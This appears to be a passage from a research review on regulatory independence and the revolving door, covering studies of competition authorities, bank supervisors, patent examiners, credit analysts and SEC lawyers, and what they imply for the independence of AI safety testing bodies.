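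Competition authorities, which police cartels and mergers, allow a closer look at the quality of an agency's own work. Koop and Hanretty (2018), in *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, studied such authorities in 30 OECD countries from 2005 to 2014. They scored the agencies' formal independence from politicians separately from their powers. They measured quality with one-to-five-star ratings from *Global Competition Review*, a trade publication that bases its ratings on a survey of people who deal with the agencies, mostly lawyers and economists, and on its own staff's judgement.

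Their model treats quality as a hidden trait, as their earlier work did with formal independence. It allows for differences between countries and controls for staff numbers, experience, powers, EU membership and general government effectiveness. An otherwise average authority had a 20% chance of four stars or more. Raising its formal independence from average to the top fifth of the sample doubled that chance to just over 40%. A similar increase in powers had a similar effect, and each had a larger effect than hiring another 100 staff. Stronger duties to report to politicians lowered the chance to about 12%, although that effect was not significant in every version of the model.

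These effects are large, but some agencies were exceptions. Germany's Federal Cartel Office had one of the lower independence scores but still received between four and five stars. Mexico's competition commission had the highest score after a reform in 2013 but remained at three stars.

The ratings also have weaknesses as a measure of quality. *Global Competition Review* gives agencies credit for pursuing politically sensitive cases, including those against former state-owned companies. An agency that can defy ministers will find this easier, so part of the link between independence and quality may come from how the publication defines quality. And many of the lawyers it surveys work for companies that the agencies investigate.

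Guidi (2015), in *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement*, found no correlation between the independence of competition agencies and either foreign direct investment or inflation. This does not contradict Koop and Hanretty, since a competition agency can investigate cartels well without noticeably changing a country's inflation rate. So the evidence that independence improves an agency's work is stronger than the evidence that it improves economic results.

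### Which countries choose independent agencies

Countries that give agencies strong legal protection may differ from other countries in ways that also improve regulation. *A Comparative Analysis on Regulatory Independence* (Unan, 2016), a study of telecoms regulators in 36 middle-income countries, found more formal independence in countries that were more democratic and had stronger political rights, and less where the state owned more of the industry. If democratic countries also have more capable officials, anyone who simply compares countries will attribute to the statute better regulation that those officials would have produced without it.

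Koop and Hanretty tried to address this by controlling for government effectiveness, which had a large effect of its own. Such controls account only for measured differences. A stronger test would follow the same agencies before and after a change in the law. Their data include some of these reforms, but the results are mixed. Greece's competition authority gained both independence and a higher star rating after 2012. The Dutch authority gained independence in 2013, when the government merged it into a larger regulator, but its rating fell from four stars to three and a half. Denmark's authority dropped from four stars to two and a half with no change in its legal independence.

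Governments can also weaken the law itself when an agency becomes inconvenient. Unan followed the telecoms regulators of Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Tunisia from 2006 to 2016 and concluded that formal independence can erode as governments take control of budgets or remove powers. Rangoni and Thatcher (2022), in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*, describe how national politicians in Europe gave agencies significant powers over markets such as communications and energy, then politicised those agencies. A statute may therefore survive for years partly because politicians were content to leave the agency alone, though it may also have helped to restrain them.

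Koop and Hanretty expect their result to apply to other kinds of regulator, with one reservation. A competition authority oversees the whole economy, so no single industry has much influence over it. A regulator that oversees one industry deals constantly with the same firms and relies on them for information and expertise, which makes capture more likely. They suggest that a study of decision quality at such a regulator may also need to measure its independence from the industry.

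## How closeness to industry is measured

Capture is hard to detect because a decision that a company influenced can look the same as one that was simply correct.

George Stigler thought that researchers could deduce the purpose of a regulation from who gained and who lost. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, side with the economist Roger Noll, who objected that any regulation makes some people richer and others poorer, so a search for winners almost always succeeds. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, gave a mathematical counterexample to Stigler's rule. In his model, an agency under varying political pressure learns about a product over time and must decide when it knows enough to approve it. Large firms can get what looks like protection from such an agency without having captured it.

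Historical documents can mislead too. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the railroads' regulator. Olney wrote that the older the regulator got, the more it would "take the business and railroad view of things". His letter is only one lawyer's prediction, but scholars have quoted it for decades as evidence that the railroads captured the agency.

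### A standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to establish three things:

1. What the public interest required, stated clearly enough that evidence or argument could prove the statement wrong.
2. That policy shifted away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted.
3. That the industry intended the shift and took action that plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

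Suppose a testing body drafts a finding that a company's AI model could help a novice make a biological weapon, then publishes a milder version. Anyone accusing the body of giving in to the company would need a standard for what it should publish, both versions of the finding, and evidence that the company pressed for the change. Even that might not be enough, because a company that had pointed out a genuine error in the test would leave almost the same emails and drafts. The accuser would also have to show that the original finding was sound.

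Carpenter suggested in ProMarket, an online publication, looking for the public interest in statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. This gives researchers a definite standard to compare decisions with, although an industry may have shaped the statute too. The approach is less useful for the US center, which still had no statute of its own in June 2026.

Few cases meet the whole standard. Carpenter and Moss's best American candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market, but they consider it unproven that the airlines' actions caused the policy. They accept that such a strict test will miss some real capture, but think false diagnoses are the more common mistake.

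Waiting for proof is reasonable in historical research, but someone overseeing a regulator today may want an earlier warning, which measures of firms' opportunities for influence can provide.

### Five indicators

Jobs, money and information leave records that a researcher can count. The table defines five indicators and gives their values for an invented testing body that had 80 technical staff for two years, or 160 staff-years. A staff-year is one person working for one year.

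| Indicator | Formula | Invented body | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff from industry | Technical staff who worked for a regulated firm in the past three years ÷ all technical staff | 20 of 80 | 25% |
| Exit rate | Technical staff who left for regulated firms ÷ staff-years | 12 in 160 | 7.5 per 100 staff-years |
| Concentration of exits | Sum of the squares of each firm's share of those exits | 8, 3 and 1 to three firms | 0.51 |
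| Budget from firms | Money and free services from regulated firms ÷ all money and free services received | £2 million of £20 million | 10% |
| Evidence from firms | Items of evidence that firms supplied ÷ all items used in decisions | 30 of 40 | 75% |

The share of staff who came from industry measures how much a body relies on industry for expertise. It does not measure loyalty to industry, and a former employee may know where a company's safety tests are weak. The three-year window is arbitrary, so a careful researcher would try other lengths.

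Dividing exits to industry by staff-years allows comparison of bodies of different sizes and ages. But safety bodies are small, so their exit rates rest on small counts and are unreliable. If people leave independently of one another, 12 exits in 160 staff-years are consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 4 to 13 per 100 staff-years. If another five people left for unknown destinations, even the observed rate is uncertain and could be anything from 7.5 to 10.6. A precise exit rate still would not show whether officials treated future employers leniently.

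Concentration matters because officials have more reason to please a particular company if most of their colleagues end up there. The measure equals 1 when everyone who leaves joins the same firm. With three firms, its minimum is 0.33, reached when each hires the same number. Chance alone can produce a much higher score. If only three people leave, and each is equally likely to join any of the three firms, the average is 0.56, which is higher than the invented body's score. A firm that does most of the hiring in its field will also hire most of the people who leave the regulator, even without a special relationship with it, so its share of exits needs to be compared with its share of all hiring in the field.

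The budget indicator does not distinguish between donations, which a company can withdraw, and levies, which the law obliges it to pay. A body that scores zero can still depend on firms if it is underfunded.

Evidence is the hardest of the five to count, since one decisive experiment may matter more than 30 routine documents. In some fields it is normal for industry to supply a high share of the evidence. Drug companies, for instance, run most of the trials that regulators use to judge their products. A measure for AI testing would be more informative if it counted only the evidence behind the main conclusions and separately recorded how much of the companies' evidence the testers could reproduce.

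Averaging the five results into one score would bring back the arbitrary weights that weaken the legal indices. It could also hide the difference between a body that has many former company employees but no industry money and one that has industry money but no former company employees.

### Surveys and risk scores

Some influence leaves no record, so researchers also ask people about it. Maggetti's survey measure has separate indicators for independence from politicians and from regulated firms, which Restrepo Medina (2024) lists side by side in *Caracterización y medición de la independencia de los reguladores*. Politicians' influence over the budget counts against an agency's independence from them, while the indicator for firms is whether the budget is adequate. This is presumably because firms rarely set an agency's budget but can outmatch an agency that lacks money or staff.

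A survey can detect informal influence that would not appear in any personnel file. But officials have an interest in describing their agency as independent, and may not notice that they have come to think like the firms they oversee. Frequent contact is also ambiguous evidence of industry influence, because an inspector who visits a company every week may be much harder to fool than one who never leaves the office.

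A research group developed the INDIREG ranking tool for European regulators of broadcasting and other audiovisual media. *Measuring independence* (Irion and Ledger, 2013) describes the tool, which scores the risk that outsiders will influence a regulator rather than the regulator's independence. Its indicators cover five areas: status and powers, financial autonomy, the autonomy of decision-makers, knowledge, and accountability and transparency. It scores legal rules and actual practice separately.

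Including knowledge is useful for AI, because a body without its own experts has to rely on what companies tell it. But the outsiders include politicians as well as firms, so a single total would mix political independence with independence from industry. Irion and Ledger also concede that undue influence is very difficult to measure, since most of it is informal. They recommend combining the available indicators with qualitative research.

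### Two regulators, one bank

None of these measures shows whether a regulator's decisions are too lenient. Comparing two regulators' judgments of the same firm can help, because if one regulator is consistently more lenient, the firm's quality cannot explain the difference.

Firms often skew comparisons between regulators by choosing which one oversees them. Countrywide, an American mortgage lender, changed its legal form in 2007 to one overseen by a different federal regulator, after its existing regulators had become more critical of its lending. Many smaller American banks could not choose who examined them next, because rules that followed a 1994 law had a state supervisor and a federal one take turns examining state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare the supervisors.

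Each examination produced a rating from 1 (best) to 5. The 2013 version of the paper, in which Agarwal and colleagues analysed examinations from 1996 to 2010, estimates a model that in its simplest form is:

rating = bank's baseline + effect of the quarter + β × F + error

F is 1 for a federal supervisor and 0 for a state supervisor. The baseline accounts for lasting differences between banks, and the quarter term accounts for changes that affected all banks, such as a recession. β is the average difference between federal and state ratings of the same bank. The calendar determined which supervisor came next, so federal supervisors did not systematically arrive when a bank was in trouble.

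Federal supervisors gave banks worse ratings than state supervisors did, by about a third of the standard deviation of a single bank's ratings over time. Federal supervisors made 62% of all downgrades and state supervisors 38%. The gap was wider where the federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve (73% to 27%) than where it was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (60% to 40%). State supervisors made 55% of the upgrades, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. They differed most over the quality of a bank's management, probably the part of the rating that left the most room for discretion.

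Because a gap in ratings does not show which supervisor was right, Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks. In states whose supervisors were more lenient than their federal counterparts, more banks failed, and more could not repay the government money they had received during the financial crisis. This suggests that leniency delayed necessary corrections, though states may differ in other ways that affect bank failures.

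Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that officials' self-interest, including the revolving door, caused the leniency. State supervisors were more lenient where local unemployment was high, and some lacked money and skilled staff. The abstract of a 2012 draft named capture by industry as a partial explanation, but the published abstract does not. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a supervisor who spares a bank to protect local jobs is captured only if the banks worked to bring that policy about. So although the study's design is far better than most, it showed leniency without establishing capture.

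The comparison of federal and state bank supervisors has some weaknesses. Banks knew which supervisor was coming next and could tidy their accounts before a federal visit, which would make the measured gap between federal and state ratings too small. Federal examiners might also have marked banks down because they expected the state to be lenient next time, which would make the gap too large. One of the study's four authors worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of one of the regulators being compared.

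The nearest equivalent for AI would be for the British and American bodies to test the same models separately against the same criteria. If one body were stricter with every company, its methods might just be more demanding. A body that was strict with most companies but lenient with one would be more suspicious, especially if that company had hired many of the body's staff. But with so few leading developers, chance could easily produce that pattern, and voluntary access would let a company avoid the tester it liked least.

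### Interviews about AI policy

Research on industry influence over AI regulation has so far mostly identified the methods companies use, without measuring how well they work.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts from government, research and civil society in January and February 2024. They showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, which means shaping what policymakers discuss and how they frame it, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners with officials, came up in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. Information management, in which companies withhold information or disclose it selectively, came up in nine. One expert's example was OpenAI, which published less about GPT-4 than about its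 earlier models.

These numbers show which methods the experts had noticed, not whether agenda-setting changes more decisions than advocacy, or whether either changes many. The list may have prompted some of the answers, and the sample was not random. Wei and colleagues also did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. This protects the study from company spin but leaves out the people who know most about what the companies were trying to do.

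Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy, although many worried about its influence. They mainly feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, the danger that Stigler emphasised.

The interviews also show why Carpenter and Moss's first requirement is so hard to meet in AI. The experts named 14 different goals for regulation. They mentioned preventing harm in 15 interviews, but they also named innovation, privacy and competitiveness. A decision to release a model quickly might look like capture or good policy, depending on whether the observer puts safety or innovation first.

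The study contains little about the independence of testing bodies in particular. Most of its examples concern legislators, and governments had barely begun to enforce rules on general-purpose AI at the time of the interviews.

### Why news reports do not give rates

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched 100 news articles for 27 "capture mechanisms", or methods of influence, and found 249 instances. Of the articles, 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared with one another, and 75 came from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

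Two people coded each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed partly on 44 and did not agree at all on 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped cases where the evidence did not convince both of them. This is a reasonable way to build a list of categories, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team might have arrived at a different total.

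The results depended heavily on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' collection but only 3% of those from Reuters. The revolving door appeared in six of the 25 articles from the collection (24%) and four of the 75 from Reuters (5%). The combined figure of 10% reflects this mix of sources, so it doesn't estimate how common the revolving door is, either in news coverage or in practice. If the team had used 75 articles from the collection and 25 from Reuters, the same percentages would have produced about 19%.

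Even a larger and more consistent sample would not show the rate at which officials move to industry. The number of job moves in the news depends on how many people moved and what share of those moves reporters thought worth covering. Suppose ten officials leave one agency for industry and the press reports two of the moves, while four leave another agency of the same size and the press reports them all. News counts would make the second agency look twice as close to industry, although its exit rate is less than half that of the first. Six of the ten revolving-door cases that Birhane and colleagues found were in the United States and three were in the United Kingdom, but comparing the two countries' rates would require the number of officials in each who could have moved.

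The count also does not show that influence worked. The 27 mechanisms include lobbying, exaggerating what a technology can do and complaining about unfair rules, and a company can do all of these and still fail to get the policy it wants. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, each instance might be evidence of industry action, but it would not establish that policy shifted or that the public was worse off.

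Birhane and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the study descriptive and say that it does not measure the extent of capture or link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. They are less cautious in their conclusion, where they write that the findings show the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture". The study offers a detailed list of things to look for and some cases to investigate. To turn the revolving-door cases into an exit rate, a researcher would need a list of everyone who worked at the agency, the dates they worked there and where they went next.

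## What job moves between regulators and firms do to decisions

To find out how officials treated the firms that later hired them, researchers need records of each official's decisions and later career, and some way to judge whether the decisions were right. They have combined all three for only a few occupations, mainly patent examiners, government lawyers and credit rating analysts.

Elsewhere, the argument over the revolving door has relied heavily on scandals. Critics blame it for failures such as the 2008 financial crisis, and defenders say it encourages firms to comply and officials to enforce. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) calls this debate "largely binary" and argues that the revolving door is not a single practice. The best studies support that view, finding that the same officials can be lenient with one firm and do better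 work than their colleagues on other firms.

### A choice between duty and a future job

The quid pro quo hypothesis predicts that officials are lenient with firms that might hire them. The regulatory schooling hypothesis predicts that officials who want industry jobs regulate strictly or skilfully, because firms pay for proven expertise. Both assume that officials want better-paid jobs, but they differ on what firms reward.

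A simple model makes the difference exact. An official chooses how strictly to treat a firm, *s*, on a scale from 0 to 100, so as to maximise:

V(p₀ + hs) − (k/2)(s − d)²

- **d** is the strictness that duty requires.
- **V** is how much more a job in industry is worth to the official than staying.
- **p₀ + hs** is the chance of getting that job. Each extra point of strictness changes the chance by h.
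- **k** is the cost of departing from duty, which depends on the official's conscience and on the risk that a supervisor will notice.

The best choice is s = d + hV/k, where h is negative under the quid pro quo hypothesis and positive under the schooling hypothesis.

Suppose duty requires a strictness of 50, the job is worth £100,000 and k is £100. The official chooses 40 if each extra point of strictness lowers the chance of the job by one percentage point, and 60 if each extra point raises it by the same amount. Supervision that doubles k moves these choices to 45 and 55. Higher pay in industry moves them further from 50.

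Strictness toward a firm can also annoy that firm while impressing other potential employers, which know the official only by reputation. An ambitious official may therefore be strict with firms that are unlikely to offer a job and lenient with the one that probably will. In the model, h is positive for most of that official's decisions and negative for a few, so both hypotheses can be true of the same person.

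### Why firms might reward either

Most of the theoretical case for the schooling hypothesis dates from 1995. In *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, Che (1995) gave two reasons why an agency might benefit when its officials hope for industry jobs. Officials who study an industry to become employable may also regulate it better, and they may regulate aggressively to show firms how capable they are. The agency may lose its best officials to industry, but those who hope to follow them work harder.

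Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, also reached a favourable conclusion, but for a different reason. In his model, a utility company's managers and its regulators deal with one another repeatedly. If both serve for the same limited period, the company has very little incentive to invest. Staggered terms and later industry jobs for regulators can improve the company's performance, because each side can respond to how the other behaved earlier.

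Kempf (2017), in *The Job Rating Game*, applied the schooling argument to credit analysts who hope to join investment banks. An analyst chooses effort *e* to maximise:

w₀ + p(e)ΔEU − C(e)

Here w₀ is the analyst's salary, p(e) is the chance that a bank offers a job, ΔEU is the gain from taking it and C(e) is the cost of the effort. Analysts work harder until the cost of a little more effort equals what it adds to their expected gain. The incentive is strongest when the chance of an offer is one half, because someone who is almost certain to get the job, or almost certain not to, has little to gain from extra work. In Kempf's data the chance in a given period averaged 7%, well below one half, so her model predicts that analysts will work harder when banks hire more.

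Under the quid pro quo hypothesis, an official favours a firm, and the firm later rewards the official with a job. Brezis and Weiss (1997) describe a job that pays more than a former official could otherwise earn as an implicit bribe, useful where open bribes are too risky. But once the firm has its lenient decision, it could decline to hire the official. De Chiara and Schwarz suggest that it might hire anyway because a public hire shows current officials that the firm rewards leniency, which makes them more willing to cooperate. No one has to make an explicit deal, so investigators may find no evidence of one.

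The public does not always benefit when officials build expertise that firms value. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, point out that officials might favour needlessly complex rules because knowing those rules would make them more valuable to firms.

### Shared outlook and self-selection

An official's career can be associated with lenient decisions even if the official never thinks about a future job. People who have worked in an industry, or who talk to its employees every day, may come to see problems as the industry does. A contributor to ProMarket suggests that this happens to enforcement lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. They deal constantly with lawyers who defend companies and almost never with lawyers who bring private lawsuits against them, so they may adopt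 the defence lawyers' hostility to such lawsuits.

Self-selection can bias comparisons between officials who leave an agency and those who stay, because the two groups may differ in ways that also affect their work. Lucca and colleagues found that better-educated bank supervisors left sooner, so such a comparison could simply measure ability. An official might also admire a company's work, approve it for that reason and later apply for a job there.

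The explanations make different predictions, which a study can test if it has enough detail.

| Explanation | Decisions about a likely employer | Decisions about other firms | When the effect should be largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quid pro quo | More lenient | No change | When the employer is hiring, or shortly before the official leaves |
| Regulatory schooling | Stricter or more skilful | Stricter or more skilful | When good work noticeably improves the chance of an offer |
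| Shared outlook | More lenient | More lenient towards firms with similar views or methods | Soon after arrival from industry, or after long contact with it |
| Self-selection by ability | More skilful | More skilful | No change with job prospects |

### Favours for a future employer

The strongest evidence for quid pro quo comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave for the law firms that file the applications. An examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while a former examiner with a law degree can start at a law firm on up to $160,000.

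Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The office assigns applications more or less at random within narrow technical groups, so examiners cannot easily pick strong applications from a firm they like. In its simplest form, the model is:

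grant = examiner's baseline + law firm's baseline + effect of the year + β × H + error

H is 1 if the firm later hired that examiner and 0 otherwise. The baselines account for examiners who are generous to everyone and firms that file better applications. β therefore measures whether examiners were unusually generous to the firm that later hired them.

Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners were 8.5 percentage points more likely to grant a patent to a firm that later hired them, compared with an average grant rate of 63%. Without adjusting for examiner and firm baselines, the estimate was 11.9 points. Examiners who later joined law firms also had grant rates about 4.5 points higher in general, but Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to treat that difference as evidence of capture.

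An examiner might have preferred a firm for reasons unrelated to a job, so Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for patterns that only job prospects would easily explain:

- **Nearby firms.** People often choose jobs by location, so an examiner who ended up in Chicago had probably considered other Chicago firms. Examiners were 5.0 points more likely to grant patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer.
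- **The job market.** Leniency towards future employers averaged 7.4 points in years of weak job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. An examiner's admiration for a firm should not depend on the economy.
- **Old universities.** Examiners who later left tended to find jobs near where they had studied, and they granted more patents to firms there. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern. They had all chosen their universities before they decided any applications, so those decisions cannot explain the choice.

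The extra patents were also worse. Later patents cited those that examiners granted to a future employer 21–27% less often than comparable patents. Examiners usually make applicants narrow their claims, which adds about 65 words to the shortest independent claim. When the applicant's law firm later hired the examiner, the examination added 12 to 14 fewer words, which left the patent broader.

Tabakovic and Wollmann's study of examiners has come about as close as any to proving capture, because it identifies the benefit to firms and measures a loss of quality. It does not show that the firms set out to influence the examiners. Tabakovic and Wollmann think a tacit understanding is more likely than an explicit agreement. An examiner may avoid annoying a firm where they might soon apply for a job.

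Credit analysts show a similar bias. Rating agencies are private companies that grade the risk of debt, and their analysts often leave for firms whose debt they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compares departing analysts' ratings with those from other agencies. If only the departing analyst's rating rises relative to the others, an improvement in the firm's finances is a poor explanation, because the other agencies should have noticed it too.

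Credit analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, but Cornaggia and colleagues found no evidence that the analysts inflated other firms' ratings. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in ratings, which they call modest. The patent examiners' bias is 18–25% of a standard deviation, though a yes-or-no decision and a credit rating are not strictly comparable.

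Analysts who forecast companies' profits for investors face similar temptations. A 2014 study by Lourie, summarised in Kempf (2017), found that analysts became more optimistic about a company that later hired them and more pessimistic about other companies. Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2015) found that banking analysts gave potential employers especially optimistic forecasts early in the year and pessimistic ones at the end. A low forecast just before a bank announces its results makes it easier for the bank to report higher profits than expected.

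### Better work on everything else

An official who is biased towards one employer may still do good work overall. The published version of *The job rating game* (Kempf, 2020) examined this by linking the careers of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's to 24,406 ratings from 2000 to 2009. The ratings covered securitised debt, which banks create by bundling loans. About 27% of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank of the kind that sold such debt.

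Kempf judged accuracy mainly by how much Moody's later corrected a rating. A separate team made the corrections, so analysts could not protect their own records. She compared analysts who rated the same type of product at the same time, because a mortgage security in 2006 was harder to rate than many other products. According to Kempf's 2019 summary of *The Job Rating Game*, an analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than average was 5.5 percentage points more likely to get a job at one of these banks, a 78% increase.

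Kempf also tested whether the prospect of a bank job made analysts work harder, since banks might simply hire talented people. She followed the same analysts as their chances of getting a bank job changed, using sudden changes in the demand for investment bankers and departures by colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated different securities. Both methods suggested that a one-standard-deviation increase in the chance of a bank job improved accuracy by 38–44%. Differences in ability between analysts cannot easily explain an improvement in the same person's work.

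But Kempf also found signs of favouritism. Optimistic ratings did not improve an analyst's job prospects overall, but rating a particular bank's securities optimistically made that bank more likely to hire the analyst. According to ProMarket's account of her work, analysts performed worse on their future employer's securities in their final year. Such ratings were a small fraction of their work. In the 2017 draft, analysts were almost four times as likely to move to a bank whose products they had not recently rated as to one whose products they had rated.

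Patent examiners fit this pattern too. Patents granted by examiners who later joined law firms received 6–9% more citations from later patents than those granted by their colleagues, except when the applicant was a future or prospective employer. Tabakovic and Wollmann interpret this cautiously because the comparison is between different people, so the gap may reflect talent rather than effort.

Government lawyers provide a test closer to the work of a regulator. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, traced 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting, filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later left for private law firms. Winning was a poor measure of toughness because 93% of cases ended in settlements, so the paper used the damages, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case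 and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

Lawyers who left for private practice did not differ much from the rest. They obtained higher damages in cases that produced any, but were no more or less likely to pursue criminal proceedings or charge the chief executive. A clearer pattern emerged among those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC, where their experience should have been most valuable. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile on this measure of specialisation was associated with:

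- 28% higher damages;
- a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings;
- a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive, though this result was significant only at the 10% level.

These results held after deHaan and colleagues adjusted for each lawyer's education, experience and likelihood of leaving. They do not claim to have completely separated ability from effort, but they argue that the distinction matters less for policy because the SEC got tough enforcement from these lawyers either way.

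A larger weakness of the study, as evidence about independence from industry, is that it covers only cases the SEC filed, so it would miss a lawyer who persuaded colleagues not to file one. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his organisation had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before any litigation. deHaan and colleagues tried to address this gap in the data by examining highly publicised cases, which the SEC would have found hard to drop. They found no sign of weaker enforcement in those cases, but the test is indirect because the names of people the SEC investigated without charging are secret.

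The other weakness is that a law firm has different interests from the companies it defends. A company accused of false accounting wants a lenient SEC, while a law firm that specialises in defending such companies gets more work from a strict one. The firm's willingness to hire a tough prosecutor is therefore weak evidence of whether a regulated company would hire the official who had just fined it.

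### Whether firms hire strict regulators

Bank supervisors often go to work for banks. Lucca and colleagues collected about 35,000 CVs from a professional networking site, covering current and former staff of American bank regulators over 25 years. For each state and year, they compared the number of people joining and leaving the regulators with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as orders to stop a dangerous practice.

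More bank supervisors left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, and even more people joined the regulators. If banks rewarded leniency, fewer supervisors should have left at those times. The pattern held when Lucca and colleagues compared states within the same year, so national booms and recessions cannot fully explain it. Similarly, in the earlier comparison of federal and state bank supervisors, state regulators lost more staff to the private sector when they gave banks harsher ratings.

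Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve", and its main weakness is that it does not link individual supervisors' decisions to their next jobs. A state with unusually strict enforcement could have many departures even if the supervisors who left were its most lenient. Strict enforcement might also make banks want experts in the rules, whatever they had done in office.

In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied the executives of American financial firms from 2001 to 2015. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that 31% of the 994 firms in their sample had at least one director or senior executive who had worked for a financial regulator.

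Shive and Forster found that a firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry on the day it announced hiring someone from an agency that regulated it. Investors might have expected either favours or expertise. In the quarter after the hire, the firm-specific part of share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average, and firms borrowed less relative to their size. Neither change followed when a firm hired someone from an agency that did not regulate it, or an executive with no regulatory experience.

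Shive and Forster's study suggests that firms often hire former regulators to manage risk, perhaps because a regulator has told them to. It found little evidence of fewer enforcement actions or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire, and concludes that any exchange of favours was "not flagrant". But the study could count only public actions, so it would miss a supervisor's quiet decision not to raise a problem. It is therefore better evidence of what former regulators do for firms than of how they behaved in office.

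### Officials who come from industry

Officials who arrive from industry may still see their old employer's work sympathetically, even though they have no need to earn a job offer from it. The early evidence concerns the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telecoms. According to deHaan and colleagues, Gormley (1979) and Cohen (1986) both found that commissioners with industry experience were more supportive of the industry's interests.

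The economist Ernesto Dal Bó objected that neither study clearly separates the effect of a commissioner's career from that of their political party. A president who wants lighter regulation may appoint people from industry because they already agree with the president. Their votes would then reflect the president's choice rather than a previous employer's influence. Independence from politicians and independence from industry are especially hard to distinguish here.

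deHaan and colleagues also looked at SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms. In a smaller sample of 195 observations, each pairing one lawyer with one case, they found no systematic difference between these lawyers' results and those of their colleagues. Here too, the lawyers came from firms that defend companies, not from the companies themselves.

A more recent study of a narrower tie, Kubic, Silva and Toynbee (2026), did find an effect. It examined SEC accountants who had worked for audit firms, the companies that check other companies' accounts. When these accountants reviewed a company's financial statements, they were less likely to detect an error if their former employer was the company's auditor. One of the researchers writes in McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that this happened even though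 the accountants had no financial stake in the auditor or continuing relationship with it.

The effect faded as the accountants spent more years at the SEC. The paper attributes it to professional loyalty that weakens over time, but people trained at the same firm may also learn the same methods and overlook the same mistakes. Either would be a form of shared outlook, but they suggest different remedies. Loyalty is a reason to keep new recruits away from their former employer's work, while common training is a reason to pair them with a reviewer trained elsewhere.

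Shared training is a serious concern for a body that tests AI models, because a researcher who helped design a company's safety tests may hold the same assumptions that made those tests weak. The SEC evidence also suggests that a new recruit's independence depends on which company's work is under review. A count of staff from industry would not show this.

### Why the results disagree

Kempf proposed the most useful explanation for the conflicting results, which is that the studies measure different parts of an official's work. Studies of an official's dealings with the firm that later hired them tend to find favouritism, while studies that compare all the decisions of officials who leave with those of officials who stay tend to find normal or better performance.

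Suppose an official oversees 20 firms equally. She is ten points too lenient with her future employer and two points stricter than duty requires with the other 19, so her decisions are on average 1.4 points too strict. A study of her whole record would support the schooling hypothesis, even though a study of her decisions about her future employer alone would support quid pro quo.

If a regulator oversees only three firms and behaves in the same way, her decisions are on average two points too lenient. The benefits Kempf found therefore depend partly on the size of the market. The analysts she studied rated many banks' securities, so most of their work could improve their reputation without offending a likely employer. AI safety bodies examine models from very few leading companies, and almost any of those companies might hire the examiner. The patent evidence makes this more worrying, because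 examiners were lenient with the firm that eventually hired them and also with other firms where they might have worked.

Firms can reward good work only if they can see it. Moody's ratings were public, and so were the later corrections and losses that showed which analysts had been right. If a testing body keeps most of its results confidential, a company knows how an official treated its own models but much less about how well the official tested a rival's. This weakens the reward for general skill but not the reward for pleasing one company. Officials can partly solve this by building a reputation through published research.

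How much discretion an official has may also matter. In the simple model, weak supervision means a low k, so any career incentive has a larger effect. Consistent with this, studies found clear bias at the patent office and little at the SEC. Patent examiners decide individually, and although a supervisor must review every application from a junior examiner, Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the approval as mostly a "rubber stamp". Supervisors are busy, and rejecting an examiner's work slows the unit's output. SEC lawyers usually work in small teams on public cases in federal court, where laziness or favouritism would be easier to notice.

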